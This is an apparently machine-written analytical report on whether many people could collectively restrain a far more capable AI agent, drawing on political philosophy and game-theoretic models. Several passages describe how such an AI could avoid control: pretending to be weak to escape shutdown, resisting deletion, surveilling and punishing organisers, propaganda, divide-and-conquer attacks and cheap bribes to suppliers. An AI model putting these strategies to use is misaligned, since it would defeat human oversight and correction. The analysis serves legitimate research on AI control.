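# Collective action by many people against a vastly more capable AI agent

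## The question and the concepts it needs

Collective action against a more capable agent is the problem of how a large group of people, each too weak to succeed alone, can together make one stronger party follow a rule. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, notes that economists and political scientists have long studied how to restrain an agent far stronger than its subjects. That agent was usually a ruler or a government. In the artificial intelligence (AI) version, about eight billion people face a single AI agent, a system that pursues goals without step-by-step instructions, and it outthinks each of them. They want it to obey a rule, such as not taking control of a power grid without permission. No one person can enforce the rule, and it is an open question whether all of them, or a large part of them, could do so together.

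In this report, "dominant agent" means the one party whose abilities far exceed those of each person it faces. It may be one AI system or a set of copies acting together. Because the definition compares the agent with each person separately, a dominant agent can still be weaker than a large group of people acting at the same time.

### An old problem with one assumption removed

Political philosophers have often assumed that no person is strong enough to ignore the rest. Hobbes granted in *Leviathan* (1651) that some people are plainly stronger or quicker than others, but held that these differences count for little because the weakest can kill the strongest "by secret machination or by confederacy with others". Leaving science aside, he thought minds even more equal than bodies, because practical judgement comes from experience and everyone gathers experience at the same rate. Three centuries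 later, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the point more cautiously in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He wrote that no individual can dominate others for more than a short time without cooperation. People who can all hurt one another therefore have a reason to accept limits on what they do.

Most of this would not hold for a sufficiently capable AI. Software that runs in thousands of copies and pools what they learn gathers far more experience in a day than a person does, so Hobbes's argument about minds fails for it. Secret plots fail against an agent that reads the plotters' messages. Hart's phrase about cooperation also matters, because a human tyrant needs soldiers and clerks, who may desert, whereas copies of an AI could fill those posts. Confederacy is the only one of Hobbes's two ways to bring down the strong that might still work.

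In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they "could never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that justice would not bind us towards them, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. On his theory, justice has authority because it is useful, and the strong would gain nothing by observing it towards such creatures. If an AI were dominant, people would be in the position of these creatures, and on Hume's account their protection would be the AI's kindness, which it may lack.

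Hume thought that animals plainly stand in this position. He wrote that Europeans were tempted to imagine that the native peoples they met did too, and so threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. A mistaken belief in one's own superiority can therefore be enough to cause such treatment. Hume also observed that men, when united, are strong enough to subjugate women, but that women can commonly break up the men's alliance through persuasion and charm. A persuasive AI agent might break up a human alliance against it in the same way.

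The American political philosopher John Rawls listed the conditions under which people have reason to cooperate on fair terms. Two of them are that nobody can dominate the rest and that "the united force of others" can block anyone's plans. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, quote the passage and doubt that it would hold for AI, because even a system of roughly human ability could copy itself easily, last indefinitely, and run in numbers limited only by the supply of computing power. They leave open whether such an agent would be our rough equal. Their argument applies more to equality between individuals than to united force, and people acting together might still be able to block an agent that no individual could match.

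### How an AI can outmatch people

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) sums up the advantages of AI agents as "speed, scale, and smarts". A finer division is more useful for studying resistance, because each advantage changes a different kind of model.

- Planning. An agent that foresees people's replies several moves ahead can choose whom to reward and whom to threaten. This matters most in models of divide and conquer, which means defeating a group by treating its members differently or attacking them in turn.
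- Speed. Models in which people punish a breach assume that the punishment comes in time. An agent that finishes before anyone notices has nothing to fear from it.
- Number of copies. Copies add to the agent's strength and replace human helpers, so they raise the number of people who must act. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes groups of AI agents whose joint intelligence may grow with their number and with how densely they interact, as far as computing power allows.
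- Persuasion. This works on what people believe about the agent and about each other. It affects models in which each person acts only if others will.
- Surveillance. An agent that sees who is organising can strike at the first few, which changes any model in which early movers run a risk.
- Independence from human supply. An agent that needs no human labour or electricity leaves people little to withhold, which matters in any model where they win by refusing to cooperate.

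A system may be far ahead on one of these and behind on another. Treating many copies as one agent is also an assumption, and *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) gives a reason to question it. In its model, an AI can gain power at full speed only by switching on a second AI that specialises in gathering power. The first AI would then have the same trouble controlling the second that people have controlling the first, so it refrains. The argument assumes that the two systems have different goals, so it would not apply to exact copies that share one goal.

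Howells-Whitaker and Lazar wrote in July 2026 that existing AI agents reason competently across many fields and carry out complex tasks over extended periods. Their most striking example is Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026. In tests it found and exploited serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, almost always with no human help after the first instruction. Kolt describes a company founder who hands market research, a product prototype and a pitch to investors to a team of agents and leaves them unsupervised. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also find current models deeply inconstant, and call it fanciful for now to think that one could pursue a conception of the good over a lifetime as a person does. Anthropic could also still decide to keep Mythos Preview from the general public, which would be unlikely if the model already outmatched humanity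 as a whole.

### Whose goals the agent serves

Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals match those of the people it affects. A taxi driver on a meter who takes the long way round is poorly aligned with the passenger, though he may be an excellent driver. Researchers often use the word more narrowly, for a match with what the designers want. An AI that does exactly what its ten owners ask may be perfectly aligned in this narrower sense while it works against everyone else. Thompson models the extreme case, an AI that gives human welfare no weight.

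An ordinary citizen who sees a powerful AI ignore the rule may not be able to tell whether it is pursuing its own goals or serving a small group of people. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) describes how the second case could lead to the first: AI concentrates power in fewer hands, and as society comes to rely on models whose workings nobody can see, power may pass from the people who deploy them to the systems themselves. The members of a small group have bodies and bank accounts, courts can try them, and their staff can resign, so many of the old remedies against rulers still apply, at least while the group depends on anyone else. If the AI has its own goals, people would have to act on the machine and on whatever it needs to run.

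### Why a large group may fail to act

A collective action problem arises when a group would gain if its members acted, but each member has reason not to. The textbook chapter *Collective Action Problems* describes the problem more generally as one in which intelligent agents each act rationally in their own interest and together produce an outcome that none of them wants.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, makes this precise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each person, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. If everyone in a country drives on the left, no driver gains by moving to the right alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

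The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of people each choosing what is best for themselves and ending with a result they all like less. Suppose that two flatmates share a kitchen. Cleaning takes 3 units of effort from whoever does it, and each flatmate's cleaning gives both of them 2 units of benefit. If both clean, each ends with 4 − 3 = 1. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one cleans, the cleaner gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the other gets 2. Each is therefore better off not cleaning, whatever the other does (2 beats 1, and 0 beats −1). So neither cleans and each gets 0, although both would prefer the 1 they would get if both cleaned. A flatmate who enjoys the clean kitchen without cleaning is free riding, which means sharing in a benefit while leaving the work to others. The temptation to free ride is stronger in large groups. In a population of eight billion, one person's effort hardly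 changes the result, but that person still has to make the full effort.

In a coordination problem, by contrast, each person wants to act if enough others do, but not otherwise. For example, twenty people in an office might each want to sign a complaint about their manager, provided that at least nine colleagues also sign. The threshold, the number who must act for the action to succeed, is ten. Everyone signing and nobody signing are both Nash equilibria. Because the staff don't want to free ride, they only need assurance that enough colleagues will sign, and a believable promise from those colleagues would provide it. In the flatmates' case, a promise changes nothing unless something enforces it.

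That assurance often depends on common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. If each of the twenty learns by private letter that the manager has falsified the expenses, each may still wonder whether the rest know. Reading the letter aloud at a staff meeting would remove that doubt. An AI that controlled people's private channels could therefore hinder a revolt without hiding any facts, by keeping people unsure of what their neighbours had heard.

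Economic models of a powerful AI tend to settle this difficulty by assumption, but in opposite directions. Gans starts from a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can seize everything held by a weaker party. He ranks people by strength from 0 to 1 and adds an AI whose strength is above 1 and which can always use more resources. In the only equilibrium, the AI takes everything. The proof is trivial, as Gans remarks, because the model lets agents use power without any loss to themselves and rules out coalitions. If coalitions were allowed, several people together might be stronger than the AI, and the result would no longer follow.

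In Thompson's simplest model, the AI needs zinc, which people own, and it chooses whether to buy it or steal it. People then choose whether to punish theft. The AI likes unpunished theft best, trade next, and punished theft least, so it trades if it expects punishment. People will punish only if that leaves them better off than letting the theft pass. The model treats humanity as a single player, acting through government, with one set of interests and one decision. If eight billion people decide separately, those who carry out the punishment bear the burden while everyone shares the benefit, as with the flatmates' kitchen. Actual people would fall somewhere between Gans's assumption that people never act together and the assumption in Thompson's simplest model that they already do.

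### What a constraint can be

People can constrain an agent by withholding labour, electricity, computer chips or money. They do not need more force than the agent has, but withholding these things works only to the extent that the agent would be worse off without them.

Shutdown is more direct, but a policy of shutting down whatever looks dominant can leave people unable to tell which agent is dominant. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) illustrates this with a small game in which people do not know whether a highly capable AI is aligned. Suppose, for illustration, that an aligned one is worth 10 to them, a misaligned one is worth −100, and one in ten is misaligned. Letting a highly capable AI run then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so people shut down every AI they recognise as highly capable. If such AIs are rare enough that people let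 apparently weak ones run, a capable AI can gain by pretending to be weak. Even an aligned one does so whenever the value of staying in operation, multiplied by its chance of escaping detection, exceeds what it loses by pretending.

A legal sanction is a penalty for a breach of law. Thompson lists fines, caps on electricity and computing power, loss of internet access, and forfeiture of a bond that the AI has posted for good behaviour. A fine deters only an agent that has a use for money, so limits on electricity and computing power look more dependable. Kolt argues that AI agents become subjects of law in practice once they take consequential actions, because their conduct either complies with the law or breaks it. But they have no legal personality, and it is hard to hold a human founder liable for what autonomous agents do.

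Finally, people can agree on a rule in advance, before anyone knows who will hold power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the United States and China, which could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it is first to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. A guaranteed 20% of all power and resources has the same expected size as a 20% chance of getting everything, but a party that values the first share more than the last will prefer the guarantee. Once one side has won, however, it no longer has an incentive to share. Hobbes thought that even ordinary promises bind people only through fear of what follows if they break them. Unless the builders have given the AI the goal of keeping the rule, an advance agreement therefore needs a believable threat of refusal, shutdown or sanction, and enough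 people willing to carry it out.

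## Models of how many people must act

### Olson on group size

A large population can outweigh a dominant agent only if enough of its members act. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups supply shared benefits less readily than small ones. Suppose some farms can lobby, at a cost of 100, for a grant of 1,000 that the government would split equally among them. With 5 farms, each would receive 200, so any one of them would gain by lobbying alone. With 20, each would receive 50, so none would lobby alone, even though together they would gain 900. Large groups are also harder to organise. Olson concluded that they act mainly when someone compels their members, or when participants get something that others do not, such as the insurance that some trade unions offer only to members.

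The claim can fail for benefits that do not shrink as more people share them. If a household values a flood siren at 200, it still does when its neighbours can hear the siren too, and a larger group of households is more likely to include one that wants the siren enough to pay for it. Freedom from a hostile AI is a benefit of this kind. The claim can also fail when stakes are very unequal, because a government or a large company may gain enough to act alone.

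Restraining a dominant agent would probably take many people, unlike buying a siren, which one household can do. Each person's effort changes the result only if the others fall exactly one short of the threshold. Suppose that success needs just over half of the population, and that each of the others acts with probability one half. With 100 others, the chance that exactly 50 of them act is about 8%. With eight billion, the chance that exactly half act is about 1 in 110,000, and it is practically zero if people are even slightly more or less likely than one half to act. Someone who cares only about their own gain would therefore join only if victory were worth 110,000 times what they give up by taking part. To save their own life, such a person might spend ten minutes signing a petition, since 110,000 times ten minutes is about two years. They would not give up a whole day, since 110,000 days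 is about 300 years.

### Weingast's game

Free riding matters less when a few large groups make the decisions, because each group knows that its choice affects the outcome. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem between such groups. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) assigns numerical payoffs to the game for laboratory experiments. In its simplest form, the game has a ruler, two groups (A and B), and three steps.

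1. The ruler decides whether to violate the rights of both groups.
2. If he does, each group decides whether to challenge him or acquiesce, without knowing what the other will do.
3. The violation fails if both groups challenge, and succeeds otherwise.

A successful violation costs each group 6 and brings the ruler 3 from each, because half of what he seizes goes to waste. A challenge costs a group something whether or not it succeeds. If that cost is 1, the groups face these results after a violation:

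| | B challenges | B acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| A challenges | A −1, B −1 | A −7, B −6 |
| A acquiesces | A −6, B −7 | A −6, B −6 |

If A expects B to challenge, A should challenge too and lose 1 instead of 6. If A expects B to acquiesce, A should acquiesce too and lose 6 instead of 7. The same holds for B. So there are two equilibria after a violation, one in which both challenge and one in which neither does.

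If the ruler expects both groups to challenge a violation of their rights, and a failed violation would leave him worse off than no violation, he respects those rights. If he expects them to acquiesce, he violates their rights and nobody punishes him. Both outcomes are equilibria of the whole game, with the same players and payoffs. Two countries with identical constitutions could therefore differ in whether their rulers obey them, only because people in each country expect different things of one another. Weingast calls limits on a ruler self-enforcing when it is in the ruler's own interest to respect them.

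In this example A should challenge if it thinks that B will do so with a probability above one in six. Two groups can meet this condition fairly easily, but if there were 20 groups and all of them had to join, each would need to believe that the other 19 would all join with a probability above one in six. If the groups decide independently, each must be at least 91% sure that each of the others will join. A plan against an AI that requires every major country to take part would therefore be fragile even if each country were fairly reliable. The game also becomes harder for the groups if the ruler can violate one group's rights and share the proceeds with the other. Cason and Mui point out that respect for rights is then no longer an equilibrium of a single round.

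The game assumes that the groups see the violation in time to reverse it and that a joint challenge always succeeds. Both assumptions are doubtful for an AI. The second is plausible for a ruler who needs the support of at least some of his subjects, but not for an AI that needs neither group.

### A shared standard for what counts as a violation

Groups that are willing to resist together may still disagree about when. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, study this problem with a model of one seller and two buyers, which they say applies equally to a sovereign and citizens. In each period the seller can do things that benefit him and harm a buyer. A buyer can punish him only by refusing to trade in the next period, and only a boycott by both buyers is enough to deter him. Each buyer has their own view of what counts as a breach of contract, which neither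 the seller nor the other buyer can observe.

Both buyers see everything the seller does, but neither can tell whether the other considers a given act a breach. Hadfield and Weingast propose an institution that publicly classifies acts as breaches or not. The institution can be a court or a person, such as the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland, and it needs no police. It must be common knowledge among the buyers and the seller that all three consult the institution. The buyers can then boycott at the same time without speaking to each other, and the seller can predict which acts will provoke a boycott.

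For a boycott to work, each buyer must prefer the public standard to having no deterrence. A buyer gives something up by boycotting, so she will take part on the other's behalf only if the standard protects enough of what she cares about herself. The standard must therefore serve everyone whose participation is essential, but Hadfield and Weingast add that it does not have to serve anyone else. A standard directed at an AI could give good protection to the countries that make computer chips and little to people whose participation isn't needed.

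The standard must also be clear and stable, and people must be able to apply it to acts that nobody foresaw. It can't be very vague, because each buyer has to predict how an act will be classified and be confident that the others will predict the same. "Do not take control of a power grid without permission" might be clear enough, but "Do not manipulate people" probably would not be, unless a body that people accept could rule quickly on new cases. Applying Hadfield and Weingast's model to an AI would also require weakening its assumption that buyers observe everything, since an AI can do much that people never see.

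A public standard can also coordinate a ruler's own staff. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that human rights laws that are common knowledge shape how administrators expect each other to respond to an order to violate rights. An official who expects colleagues to refuse has more reason to refuse too. The engineers and managers around an AI might respond this way, but exact copies of the AI would have no reason to refuse an order from another copy.

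### The regime-change model

Weingast's groups know what it takes to win, but people facing a powerful AI would have only rough and differing estimates of its strength. Economists study such situations with global games, coordination games in which each player has slightly different private information about a fact that matters to all of them. In 1998, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied them to attacks on currencies. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan note in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (2007) that the same model fits bank runs and revolts against a dictator.

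In the model, the population is so large that no single person affects the result. The regime's strength, S, is the share of the population that must attack to bring it down. Everyone decides at the same moment whether to attack. An attacker loses t, a number between 0 and 1, and gains 1 if the regime falls, so they end with 1 − t if it falls and −t if it survives. Someone who does not attack gets 0 either way. A person should attack if they think the chance of success is greater than t.

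If S lies between 0 and 1 and is common knowledge, there are two equilibria, much as in Weingast's game. Either everyone attacks and the regime falls, or nobody does and it survives. There is only one equilibrium if each person instead sees only a private estimate of S, with some random error, and there is no informative public information. In that equilibrium, the regime falls if S is below 1 − t and survives if S is above it. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) credits this result to Morris and Shin and sketches the proof.

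Suppose that people attack whenever their estimate of the regime's strength is below some cutoff. Stronger regimes produce higher estimates and so face fewer attackers. At some critical strength, S*, the share who attack is S*, exactly enough to bring the regime down. At that strength, each person has probability S* of getting an estimate below the cutoff. A person's estimate is below the cutoff when their error is less than the cutoff minus S*.

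A person whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff knows that the regime survives if it is stronger than S*, which is true if her error is smaller than that same gap between the cutoff and S*. She therefore thinks that the regime survives with probability S* and falls with probability 1 − S*. At the cutoff she must be indifferent between attacking and staying at home, so the chance of success must equal t. This gives 1 − S* = t, or S* = 1 − t. The result does not depend on the size of the errors, so it holds for both rough and very good estimates.

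Assuming that people have no informative public information is a strong condition, and Angeletos and his co-authors show in the 2007 paper how far it can be relaxed. If people share a forecast of S with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single equilibrium is guaranteed only if each private estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.025 or less. If private estimates are less precise than that, two stable outcomes can return. A trusted public report on an AI's weaknesses could then help people bring down a system that would otherwise have survived. It could also leave a weaker system standing if everyone read the report and expected the others to do nothing.

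### Three zones of strength

With t = 0.3, the critical strength is 0.7, and regimes fall into three zones.

- Below 0.7, the regime falls.
- From 0.7 to 1, it survives, although the whole population attacking together would bring it down. Too few people are confident enough that the others will join.
- Above 1, no number of people is enough.

These zones define "vastly more capable" more usefully than a comparison with one person does. An AI may outthink everyone alive and still have a strength of 0.1, if a tenth of the population could cut off its electricity and chips. Only an AI with a strength above 1 could withstand an attack by everyone. Between 0.7 and 1, collective action would fail in practice, but that could change if people coordinated better or had less to lose by attacking. In a population of eight billion, a strength of 0.7 means 5.6 billion people must act, so real cases in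 the lowest zone probably involve an AI that relies heavily on people.

The parameter t is the chance of success at which attacking becomes worthwhile. If an attacker gains g when the attack succeeds and loses l when it fails, t is l / (g + l). This is 0.5 when the loss equals the gain and 0.9 when the loss is nine times the gain.

An AI could protect itself by raising S or t. It could raise S by storing copies of itself in many countries, building its own power supply, or replacing workers who might strike. It could raise t by identifying organisers and cutting them off from their bank accounts. *Reputation in Repeated Global Games of Regime Change with Exit* (2024) describes a human version, in which citizens facing an autocrat would like a successful revolution but fear punishment if it fails. Suppose S is 0.6 and t is 0.3, so the AI would fall. It would survive if it raised S to 0.75,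 or if it kept S at 0.6 and raised t to 0.5, which lowers the critical strength to 0.5. If t were 0.9, even an AI with a strength of 0.15 would survive.

Threats can backfire, however. In *Signaling in a Global Game* the ruler can make attacking less worthwhile at some loss to himself, as a central bank does when it raises interest rates to defend its currency. Very weak rulers would lose more than they gained by doing this, and very strong ones do not need to, so a ruler who does it reveals that he is somewhere in between. Angeletos and colleagues show that this creates many equilibria. In some, people hold back when they see the measure, and in another they ignore it, so the ruler gains nothing by taking it. Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, finds in a specific version of the model that when private information is imprecise, the possibility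 of signalling helps strong rulers and hurts weak ones. An AI that cracked down on the first few organisers might therefore reveal to everyone else that it had something to fear from them.

An AI agent might do better to appear strong. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013) models a regime that uses propaganda to seem harder to overthrow than it is. In an earlier version with the same title (Edmond 2011), the regime is more likely to survive when citizens get more information and less likely to survive when that information is more reliable. Reliability has exactly twice the effect, so equal percentage increases in both lower the regime's chances of survival. An AI that wrote much of what people read could increase the amount of information without making it more reliable, and people would then lose the benefit of greater reliability.

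A failed attack can also discourage later ones. In a model by Angeletos and colleagues, people can attack repeatedly, and if the regime survives the first attack, everyone learns that it is not among the weakest. There is then always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks again. A new attack becomes possible only if people learn enough from other sources to offset the discouragement, so long quiet periods can precede a sudden revolt. The basic model keeps the regime's strength fixed, but an AI might grow stronger during the quiet periods. A premature challenge would then both discourage people and give the AI time to become harder to defeat.

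The model's most doubtful assumption is that someone who stays at home gets 0 even if the regime falls. This fits a currency trader, who profits from a devaluation only by betting on it, but it fits people threatened by an AI less well, since its defeat would make everyone safer, including those who did nothing. Suppose that nine-tenths of the benefit reaches everyone and only one-tenth depends on having taken part. Joining then adds at most 0.1 to a person's payoff and subtracts 0.3, so a self-interested person stays at home whatever S is. The three zones therefore apply to an AI only if people get something substantial from taking part, such as the respect of their neighbours or an official reward. Otherwise Olson's problem returns, and the result is worse than in the model.

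### Lanchester's square law

People who expect greater numbers to win are sometimes imagining a physical fight, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester analysed in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Suppose one side has A fighters, each with effectiveness a, and the other has B fighters, each with effectiveness b. If every fighter can shoot at any opponent, the first side loses fighters at the rate bB and the second at the rate aA. The quantities aA² and bB² then both fall at the rate 2abAB, so the difference between them stays constant. The side that starts with the larger quantity wins, so a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the square of the number of fighters.

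One fighter facing 1,000 opponents at once must therefore be a million times as effective as each of them to match them. The number is squared because 1,000 opponents do 1,000 times as much damage as one, and there are also 1,000 times as many to defeat. A single AI fighting eight billion people would need to be 64 billion billion times as effective as a person, so by this calculation humanity looks safe from almost any single opponent.

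This result no longer holds if the AI can copy itself, because its strength also grows with the square of its numbers. A thousand copies, each as effective as one person, would match the 1,000 people. More generally, it takes n√e people to match n copies that are each e times as effective as a person. A million copies, each 10,000 times as effective as a person, would match 100 million people. That is about 1% of humanity, so S in the regime-change model would be roughly 0.01. A hundred million such copies would match 10 billion people, and S would be 1.25. This would move the AI from the lowest zone to the highest without any copy becoming more capable. Computing power limits how many copies can run, but copies that share one goal have no free riders and need no assurance that the others will act.

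The result also depends on everyone fighting at once. If only ten of the 1,000 people can reach the lone fighter at a time, with others stepping in as they fall, it takes damage at a hundredth of the rate at the start of the full attack, and the advantage it needs drops from a million to about 20,000. (Both figures assume that the fighter weakens as it takes damage. If it fought at full power until it fell, it would need half the advantage.) Most people could do nothing directly to an AI in a distant data centre. Those who could switch off its power, block its network traffic or find flaws in its software might number in the thousands, and adding another billion people who can do none of these would not help them.

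Lanchester's law also assumes that all the fighters fight, so it leaves out the problem that the other models address. It describes attrition, but people can strike or refuse to sell to an AI without destroying anything. The number needed for a strike depends on what work the AI cannot yet do for itself. A few thousand people who run the only factory for a vital part could be enough, however many copies the AI had, as long as it had no stockpile of the part and could not run the factory without them.

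## Models of divide and conquer

In most of the models so far, the dominant agent treats everyone alike and moves against all of them at once. Even when people are strong enough to win together, the agent may do better by dividing them, either by attacking them one at a time or by paying them to stay out of the fight.

### Attacking one victim at a time

*First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models an attacker and two possible victims, A and B. The title echoes Martin Niemöller's lines about people who kept silent while the Nazis came for others. The attacker knows what it would gain by conquering each victim. The victims don't know these gains but do know that A is the more valuable target. Each attack lowers the attacker's payoff by an amount c, which can include damage to its reputation. The game has three steps.

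1. The attacker decides whether to attack A.
2. If it does, A surrenders or fights. If A fights, B sees this and decides whether to join.
3. Unless A and B have fought together, the attacker decides whether to attack B too. B then surrenders or fights alone.

Suppose that each of two victims loses 1 if conquered and 0.2 if it fights, and that the attacker wins with probability 0.9 against one victim and 0.3 against both. A victim then loses 1 by surrendering, an average of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 by fighting alone, and an average of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 by fighting alongside the other, so fighting is better than surrendering only if both victims fight.

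In Weingast's game, each group may hold back for fear that the other will hold back too. Che and colleagues remove that fear by letting B decide whether to join after seeing A fight. If B knew she was next, she would join, and A would expect this and fight. Division can therefore succeed only because B is unsure whether the attacker also wants to target her.

If B stays out, she expects to lose 1 multiplied by the probability that she is next. If she joins, she expects to lose 0.5. She therefore stays out if the probability is at most 0.5. In general, the cutoff is

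(p₂ × loss + cost of fighting) / loss,

where p₂ is the attacker's chance of winning against both victims. If A expects B to stay out, he surrenders, and the attacker can then take B too.

Suppose that the attacker's gains from the two victims are independent, that each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that A is the victim from whom the attacker gains more. An attacker that expects no resistance attacks A if at least one of the gains exceeds c, which has probability 1 − c². It also attacks B if both gains exceed c, which has probability (1 − c)². After an attack on A, the chance that B is next is therefore (1 − c)² / (1 − c²) = (1 − c) / (1 + c).

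At c = 0.5 this is 0.33, so B can reasonably stay out. At c = 0.2 it is 0.67, so she joins. A higher cost deters some attackers, but it also leads B to think that an attacker who accepts it probably had a special reason to want A. The table shows what follows if the victims divide whenever division is an equilibrium.

| Cost of an attack | Chance that B is next if A surrenders | Response to an attack | Share of possible attackers who attack |
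|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | A and B fight together | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | A and B fight together | 22% |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | A and B fight together | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | A surrenders | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | A surrenders | 75% |

An attacker facing united victims attacks only if 0.3 times its total gain covers the cost of two attacks, so a rising cost soon deters every attacker. Once the cost passes one third, B stops joining the resistance, and attacking becomes worthwhile again for most attackers. Joint resistance is still an equilibrium at these higher costs, and if everyone expected it, nobody would attack. Che and colleagues also study an equilibrium in which the victims resist only some of the time, and attacks also jump there when the cost passes one third.

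These results have an uncomfortable implication for AI, though the paper does not discuss it. An AI agent that had behaved well for years would have a reputation to lose, so people might see the first time it seized something as an exception. If it took over the data centre of a company that had tried to delete it, other companies might conclude that only those who try to delete it are in danger.

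The model applies only if the victims have a good enough chance of resisting together, because B would never gain by joining if p₂ were 0.8 or more. It also assumes that conquering A does not make the attacker stronger. If an AI could use A's computers against B, the second attack would be easier and B would be more likely to be next. B should then be more willing to join, if she sees this in time.

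### Propaganda and treaties

B's decision depends on how closely she thinks her fate is linked to A's. Che and colleagues find that an attacker has more difficulty dividing two victims when its gains from them tend to rise and fall together. They cite Hungary, where the communist leader Mátyás Rákosi removed his opponents one group at a time and each remaining group could hope it was not next. An AI that seized electricity, which every country has, would therefore give others a clearer warning than one that seized something only its victim owned.

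A publicly known grievance against A has the opposite effect. At c = 0.3, the victims in the table unite and nobody attacks. But if everyone knows that the attacker gains an extra 0.2 from conquering A, the chance that B is next falls from 0.54 to just under 0.5, so B can stay out, and 99% of possible attackers attack A.

Propaganda can therefore help an attacker by presenting A as a special case. In the paper's formal model, the message is truthful and reveals whether the attacker values A much more than B. A lie would not work in the same way on someone who knew that the attacker might be lying, but B may want to believe it. If she can persuade herself that the danger is half what the evidence suggests, and she gives this comfort as much weight as her actual losses, her cutoff rises from 0.5 to 0.67. She may also imagine that the attacker will reward her for staying neutral, even though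 her neutrality does not reduce what the attacker would gain by attacking her. The paper compares this with the hopes that the Netherlands and Belgium placed in neutrality before Germany invaded them in 1940.

A non-aggression treaty between the attacker and B can make both victims less safe. When c = 0.2 and there is no treaty, the victims unite and 22% of possible attackers attack. Suppose a treaty lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.1 if it attacks B, and B's payoff by 0.1 if she helps A. The chance that B is next falls from 0.67 to 0.51, while her expected loss from joining A rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so she stays out. Now 96% of possible attackers attack A, and 49% go on to attack B, whereas only 22% would have fought her without the treaty. An AI's separate promise to leave one country alone could have the same effect, even if the AI would lose something by breaking it.

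A defence treaty between A and B does the reverse by penalising whichever of them abandons the other. At c = 0.5, B expects to lose 0.33 by staying out and 0.5 by joining, so a penalty above 0.17 makes her join. Attacks then fall from 75% to zero. The treaty works even if B doesn't believe she is probably next, so it is useful against an AI whose aims nobody can determine. But somebody has to impose the penalty, or B must care enough about her reputation to count breaking her promise as a loss.

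Expecting protection later can also weaken resistance now. In a version with three victims, B may not help A because she expects the third victim to help her if the attacker comes for her. Che and colleagues suggest that Russia may have expected NATO members to be less willing to join Ukraine's fight for this reason, though they do not claim that NATO's enlargement caused the invasion. Countries with strong allies might likewise be slow to help the first country an AI attacked.

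### Bribes that cost almost nothing

An agent can also divide people who know they are all targets. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can get a group to vote against its own interests at no cost, if the outsider can offer more for decisive votes than for others.

In the example from Dal Bó's 2004 draft, three neighbours own a green area, and a developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses. The sale needs two of their three votes. Suppose that each neighbour would lose 10 if it went through. The developer promises each of them 11 for a yes vote that decides the result, and 0.01 for any other yes vote. Each neighbour then faces these results:

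| How the other two vote | Result of voting yes | Result of voting no |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0.01 | 0 |
| One yes, one no | −10 + 11 = 1 | 0 |
| Both yes | −10 + 0.01 = −9.99 | −10 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so all three vote yes. The sale needed only two votes, so no single vote was decisive. The developer pays 0.03 in total, and the neighbours lose 30. The offers turn the vote into a prisoner's dilemma, so talking does not help the neighbours unless they can make binding agreements. The same method works for a group of any size and any voting threshold short of unanimity, however little the developer gains.

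Dal Bó suggests that this may help explain why some American interest groups receive political benefits worth roughly 10,000 times what they spend on politics. The figure is consistent with his model but weak evidence for it, because lobbying may seem cheap for other reasons. Rival bribers would drive up the price unless entering the contest costs them something.

To apply the model to an AI, suppose five countries supply it with computer chips and it stops working if three of them refuse. The AI could promise each country a large reward if it would have stopped working without that country's chips, and a small one otherwise. All five would keep supplying it, and it would never owe the large reward. In a mass uprising, such promises might be unnecessary, because free riding already keeps many people at home. They would be most useful against a few governments or companies, which have less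 reason to free ride.

However, the promise must be believable. Dal Bó assumes that the briber always pays, as a company might to protect its reputation. An AI that had just escaped human control might have no reason to pay. A neighbour who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the developer will pay would need a promise of more than 100 to make up for a loss of 10. A briber that never expects to pay can easily promise that much, but very large promises are harder to believe.

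### Exclusive contracts and personal rule

Companies can use a similar method to keep out competitors. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) considers a monopoly with 100 customers and a possible rival that needs at least 15 of them to survive. If 86 customers sign contracts not to buy from anyone else, only 14 are left and the rival stays away. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, since there will be no rival to buy from, but one who expects them to refuse has a reason to refuse as well.

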